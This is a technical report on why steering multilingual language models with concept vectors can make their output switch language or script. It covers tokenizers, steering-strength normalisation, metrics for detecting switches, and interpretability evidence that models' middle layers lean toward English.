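# Language and Script Switching When Steering Multilingual Language Models

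## Background: how steering works and where a model's output language comes from

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it. While the model generates text, an engineer adds a fixed vector to its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to predict the next word. The vector corresponds to a concept, and a multiplier sets the steering strength. In a multilingual model, strong steering sometimes also changes the language of the answer.

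Suppose a user asks in Spanish how to make a potato omelette, and the engineer steers with a vector for the sea. At a low strength, the answer is an ordinary recipe in Spanish. At a higher strength, the recipe is still in Spanish but calls for sea salt and mentions the waves. At a still higher strength, the answer begins in Spanish, switches to English after a sentence and stays in English, although nobody asked for English and the sea has no particular connection to it. Beyond that point, stray Chinese characters or fragments of program code may appear in the text.

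A typical language model builds an answer by choosing one text fragment after another from the same list. The language of the answer results from these choices, not from a separate setting.

### One vocabulary for many languages

These fragments are tokens: whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or single bytes. The vocabulary is the fixed list of all tokens. Most current models use a vocabulary built by byte-pair encoding. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure step by step. The algorithm splits a large sample of text into words and the words into bytes. It counts which two neighbouring tokens occur together most often, merges that pair into a new token throughout the sample (*th* and *e* into *the*, for example), and counts again, until the vocabulary reaches the desired size.

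The procedure chooses merges by frequency alone, so it doesn't separate Spanish from English, or either of them from Python. A sample rich in code yields tokens such as a semicolon followed by a line break. From the merges, Hayase and colleagues estimate that code made up about 63% of the text used to train the GPT-3.5 tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens). Llama 3 reuses the first 100,000 merges from that tokenizer and adds about 27,700 more, mainly for languages other than English. A Llama 3 model that answers in Spanish therefore generates its answer from a vocabulary that includes many code fragments.

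*Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) gives vocabulary sizes of 128,000 tokens for Llama-3.1, 151,643 for Qwen-3 and 262,144 for Gemma-3. These tokens are unevenly divided among writing systems. *NusaAksara* (2025), a benchmark for Indonesian scripts, puts 76% of Llama-3.1's tokens in the Latin script, 5% in Cyrillic and 3% in Arabic. For Aya-23, a multilingual model from Cohere, the Latin share is 68% and the Cyrillic share about 10%. The Latin share includes English, Spanish, Indonesian and much program code, so it doesn't measure how much of a vocabulary is English.

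Tokenizers split characters that have no token of their own into bytes, and many vocabularies keep 256 single-byte tokens for this purpose. How often this happens depends on the script. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with the tokenizer of Qwen3.8, a recent model with a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens, these fallback bytes make up 0.003% of the tokens in Russian web text and 45% in Amharic. To print one Amharic letter, the model may have to produce several correct bytes in a row. One wrong byte can leave an unreadable symbol, so broken symbols in steered text may not belong to any language.

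### From the residual stream to the next token

The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. This embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that the layers update. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a second part that works on each position separately. Both parts read from the stream and add their results to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far. A vector added at a middle layer can still affect the output because it stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

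After the last layer the model normalises the stream, bringing it to a standard scale, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W, which turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

y = LN(h) Wᵀ

Here h is the last residual-stream vector, LN the normalisation and y the list of scores, or logits. W has one row per token, and a token scores high when its row points in a similar direction to the normalised h. The softmax function then turns scores into probabilities:

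pᵢ = exp(yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ)

The model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts over.

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so Spanish words, English words, Chinese characters and curly brackets are all candidates for the same position. *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching* (2025) prints lists of a Qwen model's top twenty candidates in which *very*, *quite* and *here* have counterparts in *muy*, *bastante* and *aquí*. Small changes in score can greatly change the relative probabilities. Suppose *el* scores 12 and *the* scores 10. The Spanish article is then e² times as likely, or about seven times. If a disturbance raises *the* by 3 points and leaves *el* unchanged, the English article becomes nearly three times as likely as the Spanish one. Once an English word appears in the answer, it becomes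 part of the text the model continues, which makes English more likely for the rest of the answer.

Researchers also apply the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer to see which tokens already score highest, a technique called the logit lens. It gives readable results because all layers add to the same vector, so an intermediate state often lies in roughly the same coordinates as the final one. In early layers the readings can be nonsense, and the lens misses any information that does not translate into token scores. If an English word scores highest at a middle layer, the vector there lines up with that word's row of W, which is a weaker finding than "the model thinks in English". This distinction matters because part of the evidence that multilingual models lean towards English internally comes from the logit lens.

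### The steering formula and the origin of the vector

Steering replaces the residual-stream vector h at a chosen layer with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α the steering strength. The engineer has to choose the layer, often one near the middle, and the token positions: every position, or only the last. The formula goes back several years. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, trace it to work from 2023 by Turner and colleagues, who took v from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and to Rimsky and colleagues, who in 2024 averaged over many.

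The added vector αv affects the output directly because it stays in the residual stream up to the unembedding matrix, where it favours tokens whose rows align with it. It also affects the output indirectly by changing the input to every later layer, and therefore what those layers compute. Examining v alone reveals only the direct effect.

There are two usual sources for v. The older one is the difference of means. The engineer collects a set P of texts that show the concept and a set N of texts that do not, runs the model on both, records the residual stream at one layer, and subtracts the averages:

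v = mean of h over P − mean of h over N

Taimeskhanov and colleagues, for instance, have a model write 500 responses of up to 300 tokens each that express a trait such as joy. The texts in N express the opposite trait or, in another version, are whatever the model writes from an empty prompt. A paired variant, contrastive activation addition, uses one question with two answers, only one of which matches the desired behaviour. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) write the vector as the average of a(x, y⁺) − a(x, y⁻), where a is the activation, x the question and y⁺ and y⁻ the two answers. Pairing removes much of what the two texts share, such as the topic of the question. Any other average difference between the two sets remains in v, intended or not.

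The newer source is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a few active parts. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), a paper on sycophancy, sets it out in two lines:

z = σ(h W_enc + b_enc)

SAE(h) = z W_dec + b_dec

The first line encodes the activation h as a much longer list z. Training keeps most entries of z at zero; σ is the function that sets them to zero, and the b terms are constant offsets. The second line rebuilds h from z. Each entry of z is a feature, and its row in the decoder matrix W_dec is a direction d in the residual stream. To steer with a feature, the engineer sets v = d. Ready-made SAEs, including Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope, exist for several open models.

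*Right Token, Right Time* (2026) builds its steering vector from a few SAE features that are more active on texts with the target behaviour than on neutral ones, and expects this vector to carry less unrelated content than a difference of means. How far that holds depends on how much each feature's decoder direction overlaps with those of other features. If two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of c (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle), then adding α times the first also shifts the activation along the second by about α · c, as *Look Before You Steer* (2026) points out. At c = 0.2 and α = 50, that shift is 10. If a sea feature overlaps with a feature that is active on English text, steering with it would also push the model somewhat towards English, and more so as α grows.

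### Why α means little by itself

The same α can be a nudge in one model and an overwhelming force in another. What counts is the length of the push relative to the length of the vector it disturbs:

relative strength = |α| · ‖v‖ / ‖h‖

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) gives typical lengths of h at the steered layers: about 1577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B. For a vector of length 1, α = 100 is therefore 6% of the activation's length in Qwen, 13% in Gemma and almost 300% in Llama. The Qwen length is an average over the prompt. Activations in the generated answer average about 840, so the same steering is nearly twice as strong there relative to the activation.

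Steering vectors also vary in length. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen scale theirs to length 1 and use α values up to 1000 on Qwen. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) uses α values between 0.5 and 1.0, but with a steering signal of around 5,000. Comparing steering strength by α alone would therefore be wrong by orders of magnitude.

Some conventions make steering strengths easier to compare across studies. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) normalises each vector before scaling it. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) multiplies the decoder direction by the feature's highest activation during training, so α = 1 matches that activation. Neither makes studies fully comparable, because the same amount of steering disrupts the model more at some layers and in some directions than in others. Any vector causes over-steering if scaled up enough,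 meaning the output loses fluency or relevance to the prompt.

### Language, script and code-switching

Language and script are separate properties of a text. Serbian speakers use both Latin and Cyrillic letters, with a fixed mapping between the two. Karne (2026) notes in *One Language, Two Scripts* that the two spellings share no tokens, so the model receives the same sentence as two entirely different sequences. Spanish and English, by contrast, are different languages that share an alphabet and many tokens.

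A language switch here means output in a language that neither the prompt nor the instruction called for. A script switch is a change of writing system, with or without a change of language. Serbian text that changes from Cyrillic to Latin letters switches only script. The Spanish recipe that changes to English switches only language, so counting alphabets would miss it. Text that changes from Hindi in Devanagari to English switches both.

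The expected language can differ from the language of the prompt. If a user writes in German and asks for an answer in Korean, a German answer is a failure. Names and loanwords also make language switches harder to identify, since a word like *software* is ordinary usage in a Spanish sentence.

Unintended switching also differs from the code-switching of bilingual people, although papers on language models often use this term for any mixture of languages in the output. Bilingual people switch languages within a conversation or a sentence with listeners who understand both. The switch may mark a quotation, a joke or a change of topic, or supply the word that fits best. A steered model switches to English because a vector has changed its token scores, regardless of who the reader is. If the prompt itself mixes languages, a mixed answer may be appropriate.

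### The models and vectors at issue

Steering requires access to a model's activations, so most public research uses models with downloadable weights, above all the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. This report focuses on concept vectors, which are meant to convey a topic, trait or style. Taimeskhanov and colleagues test twelve typical concepts, including joy, evil, humour, lying, sycophancy, mathematics and medicine. Their list also includes coding, which needs separate treatment because an engineer who adds a coding vector may want code-like tokens. Language directions, by contrast, are directions along which text in one language differs from text in another. Engineers add them to change the output language on purpose, and experiments with them provide much of the indirect evidence on switching.

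An answer in a language the user cannot read is useless to them, however well it conveys the concept. Unexpected language mixing also happens without steering. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) describes it as a frequent complaint about multilingual models in production, and a concept vector can make it worse.

For researchers, a language switch is evidence about what the steering vector does. People usually label an SAE feature by reading the texts on which it is most active and then steering with it once, at a typical strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen object that this checks only one setting, and that the same direction may act quite differently at another strength. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, raises the related concern that a label may describe the feature's behavior only in the languages and scripts most common in training. If a vector labelled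 "sea" turns Spanish into English, it does more than its label describes. The vector may have encoded English from the start, or the model may have fallen back on English once steering disrupted its normal computation, and the two explanations call for different remedies.

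## Kinds of switch and how they are measured

A steered answer can switch out of its expected language for the whole answer, half a sentence, or a single word. It can also stay in the language but change the script. Each measure catches some of these failures and misses others, so a switching rate means little without the method used to measure it. Most published examples come from models deliberately steered along a language or script direction, or from unsteered models, so they show what the failures look like but not how often a concept vector causes them.

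### Six kinds of failure

In the simplest kind of switch, the whole answer is in another language. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav gave a small Qwen model a Chinese sentence about Bob Dylan's Nobel Prize and pushed its activations towards English. The answer began "That statement is false" and stayed in English.

With the same prompt and a push at layer 12, the model switched languages mid-sentence. The answer opens with a complete Chinese sentence, 这个说法是不实信息 ("this claim is false information"), and continues "鲍勃·迪伦(Bob Dylan)was awarded the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2016". The unsteered answer also gives the name in English in brackets, which is legitimate, but then returns to Chinese, so the failure in the steered answer begins at "was". Perhaps a name in Latin letters makes a switch easier, since the model is then continuing text that already looks English, but one sample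 can't establish that. A Spanish prompt produced an even earlier switch, "La statement you provided contains a factual inaccuracy", where only the article is Spanish.

Steering can switch the script of a model's answer while the language stays the same. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B how to manage time better, in Hindi written in Devanagari. They steered the model along a direction that separates Hindi in Devanagari from Hindi in Latin letters, and its answer began "Aapke samay prabandhan kaushal ko sudharne ke liye" ("to improve your time management skills"). Many Hindi speakers can read Hindi in Latin letters, so the user loses less than with a switch to English.

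The smallest switches are single foreign words. A steered Llama model wrote "o clarify qué te refieres" in a Spanish request for more context. *Language Confusion Gate* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains a Korean sentence about police officers entering the yard, in which the word "yard" is in English with a Korean ending attached. Stray words can also come from languages other than English. In an example from *TLPO* (Choo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), an unsteered Llama-3.1-8B included Ukrainian words in its answer to a Korean prompt.

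Code and markup are harder to separate from ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues sorted the 151,936 tokens of the Qwen3 tokenizer by script and counted 94,666 Latin tokens, 27,658 Chinese or Japanese ones, 10,355 symbols and 19,257 others. This scheme has no class for code, so the keyword *return* counts as a Latin token, like an English or Spanish word, and a curly bracket counts as a symbol, like a comma. Researchers have to check for code in a steered recipe separately, for example by counting brackets and tags and comparing the count with the unsteered answers.

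The last kind of failure is the broken character, which comes from wrongly combined bytes. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) proves that any vocabulary containing tokens that are not valid by themselves in UTF-8, the standard encoding for text, can produce invalid text. This applies to both common designs, tokenizers that build all their tokens from bytes and tokenizers that keep single bytes only as a fallback. The software that turns tokens into text then either stops with an error, drops the invalid bytes, or prints a replacement character, usually a question mark in a black diamond. If it drops the bytes, the saved answers look cleaner than what the model generated.

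### Counting characters and identifying languages

The simplest measure is the share of characters in each script, which a program can compute from the characters' Unicode numbers. It is fast and works on a single word. Srivastav used it for Chinese, and the unsteered answers to Chinese prompts scored 0.890. Digits, punctuation and Latin-script names such as Bob Dylan keep a normal Chinese answer below 1, so a score of 0.85 under steering would not indicate a switch.

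The method misses switches between languages that share a script, as when the Spanish recipe turns into English. Chinese and Japanese share many characters, and Zhang and colleagues put them in one class. Romanised Hindi counts as Latin, as English does.

Language identifiers are classifiers trained on text whose language is known. They return the most likely language for a piece of text, usually with a probability. The common ones in this research are fastText, GlotLID and langid. Srivastav used langid for the English–Spanish experiments.

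These tools need enough ordinary text. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) applied fastText only to lines of more than four words, because it is less precise on shorter ones. Garbled text is a worse problem for steering research. A classifier that has to choose from a fixed list of languages will give even gibberish a label, so over-steering can look like a switch to an unexpected language. Researchers who find steered answers in an improbable language should read a few before reporting a switch.

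The fixed list also causes problems with scripts. GlotLID has no category for the romanised form of many languages, so Gurgurov and colleagues went back to Unicode ranges when they tested their script direction on languages other than Hindi and Arabic. Unicode ranges show that a Greek answer has switched to Latin letters, but not whether it is still in Greek. When both script and language matter, someone who knows the language has to read samples.

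Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) measure the model's preference before any text appears. They add up the probabilities of all target-language tokens and of all English tokens at each of the first three steps of the answer, and subtract:

ΔM = Σ p(target-language tokens) − Σ p(English tokens)

A fall in ΔM can show that steering has brought the model close to switching while the printed answer is still in the right language. But the token lists come from script rules and word lists, and many tokens, such as *no* or *a*, belong to both Spanish and English. ΔM also covers only three steps, so it does not capture a switch in the second sentence.

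### The Language Confusion Benchmark and its pass rates

Marchisio and colleagues call output in the wrong language *language confusion*. Their 2024 Language Confusion Benchmark covers 15 languages. The monolingual part has 2,600 prompts, each to be answered in the language it is written in. The cross-lingual part has 4,500 English prompts with instructions to answer in another language.

The benchmark has two main measures. The line-level pass rate (LPR) is the share of answers in which every line is in the right language according to fastText. The word-level pass rate (WPR) looks for stray words in the answers that passed the first test:

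LPR = answers without a wrong line / all answers

WPR = answers without a wrong line or word / answers without a wrong line

A third figure, the harmonic mean of the two, is low when a model does well on only one. If a model answers 99 of 100 Arabic prompts in English and one in clean Arabic, its LPR is 1%, its WPR is 100%, and their harmonic mean is 2%.

The word test varies by script. In Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Chinese answers, it searches for words from an English dictionary, excluding capitalised entries because these are often names or acronyms. In languages with Latin letters, it searches for characters outside the language's usual set. The steered Spanish phrase "o clarify qué te refieres" would pass, because Spanish uses every letter in *clarify*. The test can also count a lower-case English technical term as an error in a Russian text, even when readers would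 find the term normal.

To limit such errors, Marchisio and colleagues removed prompts that call for a short answer, a list, code, equations or HTML, and questions about Western topics full of English names. Zhang and colleagues still chose not to use the benchmark because they found that some of the remaining prompts need mixed-language answers and that its detector sometimes gives wrong results. The pass rates also don't measure how steering affects responses to prompts that invite code or short answers, since those prompts were removed.

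The unit of counting matters as much as the detector. Suppose a ten-line Spanish answer ends with one line in English. An identifier applied to the whole answer will probably return Spanish, so the answer passes. Counted by line, 90% of the answer is correct, but it fails under the line-level pass rate because one line is in English. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) reports errors separately by token, line and whole response, which makes such differences visible.

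Choo and colleagues also report a word pass rate (WPR), but they define it as the share of all words in the right character set, whereas the benchmark defines it as a share of answers. If 100 answers each contain 200 words, including one foreign word, the first definition gives 99.5% and the second gives 0%. Choo and colleagues calculate their results both with English counted as an error and with English treated as neutral, since abbreviations and technical terms are often English. The neutral setting is a poor choice for steering experiments because it would miss a switch to English.

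### Repetition, perplexity and broken text

Language measures alone can give a high score to a useless answer. An answer that repeats one Chinese phrase up to the length limit has a Chinese share near 1. Researchers therefore also measure the repetition rate, which is the share of word sequences (often three or four words long) that repeat earlier ones in the answer.

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

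perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁))

In the perplexity formula, N is the number of tokens and p is the probability of each token given the ones before it. Perplexity is low for fluent text and high for random words. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) measures perplexity and repetition as steering strength rises in Gemma-2 2B, using vectors for fear, sadness and reduced toxicity. Past a certain strength, both worsen sharply while the steering effect increases little.

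Perplexity doesn't detect a clean switch, though. A fluent English answer to a Hebrew question is easy for most models to predict, perhaps easier than a Hebrew one. Looping text can also score well, because a sentence becomes predictable after its third repetition.

The usual check for broken text is to count replacement characters, provided the software prints them. An incomplete character at the end of an answer may only mean that the answer reached its length limit. Checks during generation have to wait until the character is complete. Choo and colleagues let the model write three more tokens before deciding whether a token has led into a wrong language, because one character can take up to four tokens with the tokenizers they used.

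### How often models switch without steering

In 2024 the problem was severe in some widely used models. Marchisio and colleagues measured a monolingual line-level pass rate of 46.0% for Llama 3 70B Instruct, and none of its answers to Korean prompts passed. Its successor, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 99.0%, about the same as GPT-4o. When the instructions were in English and asked for an answer in another language, the pass rates fell to 81.4% for Llama 3.1 and 92.4% for GPT-4o. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (Nie, Schmid and Schütze, 2025) reports a similar improvement in the smaller Llama models. Llama3-8B often switched language, mostly to English, while Llama3.1-8B almost never did.

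A stricter test also finds errors in the newer model. Zhang and colleagues had models translate English sentences into Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai, using only sentences whose reference translations contain no Latin letters. An answer failed if it contained even one character from an unintended script.

| Model, unsteered | Answers with stray Chinese or Japanese characters | Answers with stray Latin letters |
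|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5% | 12.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.0% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.2% | 1.0% |

Llama-3.1-8B can thus score almost perfectly on a line-level test and still leave Latin letters in one in twelve answers. The two results aren't strictly comparable because the tasks differ, but line-level tests overlook stray words. Results also depend on which sentences are tested. Zhang and colleagues set aside sentences where Latin letters are acceptable, and 38% of the human reference translations of those sentences contain Latin letters.

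Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before the answer, can have far higher switching rates. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, Shafique and Marchisio (2026) gave eight models mathematics problems in eight languages at four difficulty levels and told them to reason and answer in the language of the problem. They recorded the language of the reasoning and of the answer separately.

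At the hardest level, OLMo-3-7B-Think gave fewer than 90% of its answers in the correct language for seven of the eight languages, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B did so for six. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking kept its answers above 90% in all eight, although it never reasoned in Arabic when the problem was in Arabic. The three models without a reasoning stage were much more consistent. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct stayed above 90% in every language, and Phi-4-mini-instruct fell below 90% in one.

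Some of the losses are sudden. On Bengali problems, the DeepSeek model answered in Bengali 98.1% of the time at the easiest level and 0.5% of the time at the next. The share of its reasoning in Bengali fell from 97.9% to 1.6%. Its accuracy rose slightly, from 47.5% to 50.9%, so a test that scored only the final answer would have shown an improvement.

In steering research, the baseline therefore depends on the prompts as much as on the model. An experiment that used easy questions at α = 0 and harder ones under steering could show a collapse that the vector did not cause. A reasoning model also needs a separate baseline for the language of its chain of thought.

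### Confusion points

Zhang and colleagues also looked at where an unsteered model goes wrong. They call a generation step a *confusion point* if the tokens the model might pick include one in a different language from the previous token. At these points in Qwen3-8B, on the translation task above, the wrong-language token ranked first 56.74% of the time, and a right-language token was in the top three 99.29% of the time.

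Random sampling explains only part of the problem, because the top token is wrong at more than half of the confusion points. Greedy decoding, which always takes the top token, would remove sampling errors but still choose the wrong token at those points. In the same study, it only reduced the share of Qwen3-8B answers with stray Chinese or Japanese characters from 4.5% to 4.2%.

According to the second figure, a suitable token in the right language is almost always among the model's top candidates, with only a slightly lower score. This is why a filter on the candidates, such as the gate that gives the paper its name, can work. It also suggests that steering could reverse the order at such steps with only a slight push towards English tokens.

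That last step is an inference, because the percentages describe an unsteered model and apply only to confusion points, which are rare. Under strong steering, the right-language token may drop far down the list, leaving a filter little to choose from. Recording the rank of the best right-language token at each steering strength would show whether this happens.

### What a sound test reports

Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) provide the clearest direct measurement of switching when steering a concept unrelated to language, in *A Universal Vibe?*. They steered Gemma-2-9B-IT between formal and informal style with a vector built from SAE features. The model completed 20 sentence openings in each of nine languages at six strengths, from α = −150 (formal) to α = 100 (informal), for a total of 1,080 completions. About 90% stayed in the expected language. The rate was above 95% for Hebrew, Russian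 and Japanese and above 80% for the other languages, and most of the switches were to English. Retention was highest when steering toward formal style and lower when steering toward informal style.

The 90% figure pools all six strengths, including α = 0, so it doesn't separate the effect of steering from the model's ordinary errors. A sound test measures language retention at α = 0 and at each other strength, with the same prompts and sampling settings, and expresses each strength relative to the norm of the activations. It also needs enough completions to estimate retention precisely. With 20 completions per language and strength, one switch changes retention by five percentage points, and 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 70% to 97%.

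A report of switching should also include the strength of the concept, the fluency of the text, and the destination language, since a drift to English and a scatter over many languages suggest different causes. Kialy and colleagues report both strength and fluency. Formality scores fell as α rose in all nine languages, while perplexity stayed stable up to α = 100 and rose sharply beyond it. Their switches therefore happened while the text was still fluent, so general breakdown is unlikely to explain most of them.

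A combined score can hide whether language or relevance was the problem. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) takes the harmonic mean of a fastText language score and a relevance score, so a method with perfect language and 33% relevance gets 50%, the same as one with 50% on both. Other evaluations leave language out. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 methods on 15 measures, but none of them is the language of the answer, so a fluent, relevant English reply to a Korean prompt could score well. It finds that relevance and fluency drop more with prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish than with prompts in English. Its "cross-lingual retention" is the share of the steering effect that survives in these four languages.

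The remaining requirement is a control with random vectors of the same length as the concept vector. Let R(α) be retention with the concept vector and R₀(α) retention with random vectors. The total loss then splits into two parts:

R(0) − R(α) = [R(0) − R₀(α)] + [R₀(α) − R(α)]

The first bracket is the loss that any disturbance of this size causes, and the second is the additional loss caused by the concept vector's direction. Suppose retention is 97% without steering, 92% with random vectors and 80% with the concept vector. Of the 17 points lost, 5 come from the disturbance and 12 from the direction.

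Kialy and colleagues tested random vectors in English and German but scored those outputs only for formality, so it is unclear how many of their switches random vectors would also have caused. The answer may depend on the model. In Srivastav's experiments, random vectors of equal length hardly affected Qwen's output language but caused some drift in the late layers of a smaller Llama model.

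## Shared and English-leaning representations inside multilingual models

A steering vector is usually added at a middle layer, so its effect on the output language depends on what the residual stream holds there. When a model answers a Spanish prompt, its early layers hold information tied to the Spanish words and their spelling. In the middle layers, much of the information concerns meaning and is similar across prompt languages. The last layers turn this information into Spanish tokens. Researchers largely agree on this outline, but they disagree about whether the middle layers are neutral between languages or lean towards English, which affects what strong steering at those layers should do.

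### One question in three languages

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) traces these stages in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They broke its computation into features, similar to those of an SAE, and mapped which features influence which others as the model produces its answer.

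In the first layers, some features respond to signs of the language, such as an opening quotation mark in a French text. In the middle layers, features for "opposite" and for small size lead to features for large size, and these are mostly the same in all three languages. Near the output, the features for large size combine with features specific to French, and the model writes the French word. Of the 27 features that the researchers had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified maps of all three, so the three computations share a lot but aren't identical.

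The researchers then changed one part at a time. When they suppressed the features for "opposite" and put in features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" gave the opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language, and exchanging the early language features changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning. The synonym features had to be six times as active as on an ordinary prompt, and the answer changed at about four times the ordinary level in every language. Strongly activating features from an English prompt therefore doesn't necessarily make the model answer in English. But the answers were single words, so the experiment couldn't show whether a longer answer would drift to English after a sentence or two.

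The same study also measured feature overlap more broadly by comparing paragraphs on many topics with their French and Chinese translations. At each layer, it divided the number of features active on both versions by the number active on either. Relative to the overlap between unrelated paragraphs, the overlap between translations was small in the first and last layers and larger in the middle. It was also larger in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different alphabets.

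In this model, the shared features for large size still have stronger direct connections to the English words *large* and *big* than to their counterparts in other languages. French and Chinese answers depend more on additional features that promote words in a particular language. Anthropic's researchers describe the result as a multilingual representation with English as the default output. If that is right, a steering vector with no English-specific content could switch a Spanish answer to English just by weakening the features that promote Spanish words.

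### Reading the middle layers with the logit lens

Most of the evidence for an English lean comes from the logit lens. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) applied it to Llama-2, a 2023 model family whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. One of their prompts lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives a fifth, *fleur*, which the model should translate as 花 ("flower"). To make the readings unambiguous, they chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary and have single-token English equivalents.

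In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor the English one had a noticeable probability. The English word's probability then rose sharply, and the Chinese word's overtook it only near the end. In the largest model, with 80 layers, the readings were close to uniform over the vocabulary up to layer 40, favoured English from layer 41 to 70, and favoured Chinese from layer 71 on. A fill-in-the-blank task gave the same pattern.

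Wendler and colleagues also measured how closely the residual-stream vector lines up with the rows of the unembedding matrix, relative to how closely those rows line up with one another. The figure stayed near 20% until about layer 70 and then rose to 30%. Much of the middle-layer vector thus points in directions that have little effect on token scores and that the logit lens can't show. The team concluded that the middle layers work with concepts rather than translating into English and back, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model was trained on much more English. Later papers often state the finding more strongly. *LinguaMap* (2026), for example, cites it as confirmation that models like Llama-2 reason in English-based spaces.

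Single-word tasks differ greatly from ordinary writing. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had four newer models generate 720 sentences each and checked, for every word, whether its English equivalent appeared in the logit-lens readings. In one example, Llama-3.1-70B wrote in French about a boat on a lake, and the words for water, lake and sun appeared in English first, while *du* and *le* did not. Nouns and verbs generally appeared in English first more often than articles and prepositions did.

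| Model | Mandarin words whose English equivalent appeared in the intermediate readings |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 41% |

Aya-23, which was trained on 23 languages, has the lowest percentage. The percentages count appearances, so 71% doesn't mean that English dominated the middle layers 71% of the time. Schut and colleagues nevertheless conclude that models make their main choices of meaning in an English-centred space. They also report that steering vectors built from English text work better than those built from text in the output language.

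If steering disrupted only the late conversion of content words into Spanish, a Spanish sentence could keep its Spanish articles and prepositions but have English nouns.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, found the same lean toward English in natural text. They gave Llama-3 the beginnings of 1,000 Chinese Wikipedia passages and compared the next Chinese token with its English translation. From layer 17 until layer 31, close to the final layer, the English token was more probable. They also compared the middle-layer vectors of 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations, without using the logit lens. The vectors of matching sentences were more alike than those of sentences with different meanings.

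### Code as another surface form

Wu and colleagues extended the test to program code. At 6,923 commas in Python lists, Llama-2's middle layers favoured the English word *and* over the token that came next, as if the list were part of an English sentence. Before the values in function calls, the readings were closer to English names for the values' roles, such as *end*, than to the values themselves until the last layers.

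They then tried to change the code through these English words. Python's *range* function accepts either an end value alone or a start and an end. Adding the difference between the vectors for *start* and *end* at layer 17 changed as many as 67% of 159 one-value calls into two-value calls. Steering with English word vectors can thus produce correct Python when the context is a program. The last layers seem to express shared content as code much as they express it in Spanish or Chinese.

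No programming language appears to have the central role in code models that English has in multilingual models. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) compared 11 programming languages in three code models and found no universal centre. The study first had to correct for two distortions. Unrelated pieces of code already had a cosine similarity of at least 0.74, and in one model the similarity between code and English tracked program length almost perfectly. After the corrections, scripting languages such as Python and Ruby were closest to English descriptions. If strong steering pushed an English-leaning state into code, Python would therefore be a plausible language for the model to switch to. However, the study didn't test steering, and closeness to English doesn't show that such a switch would happen.

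### Moving a concept without its language

The logit lens shows which tokens a vector favours, but not whether the model uses that information. Activation patching tests this by running the model on two prompts and copying a vector from one run into the other. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) applied it to Llama 2 7B in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. One prompt asked the model to translate "book" from German into Italian, and the other asked it to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the vector at the last position of the Italian prompt into the Chinese one, at a single layer each time.

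After copying at layers 0 to 11, the model still gave the Chinese word for lemon. At layers 12 to 16 it gave *limone*, the Italian word for lemon, and from about layer 16 on it gave *libro*, the Italian word for book. At the last token position, the output language was therefore set at earlier layers than the concept, and the experiment could replace the language without replacing the concept. Dumas and colleagues note that parallel work by Fierro and colleagues on recalling facts found the reverse order.

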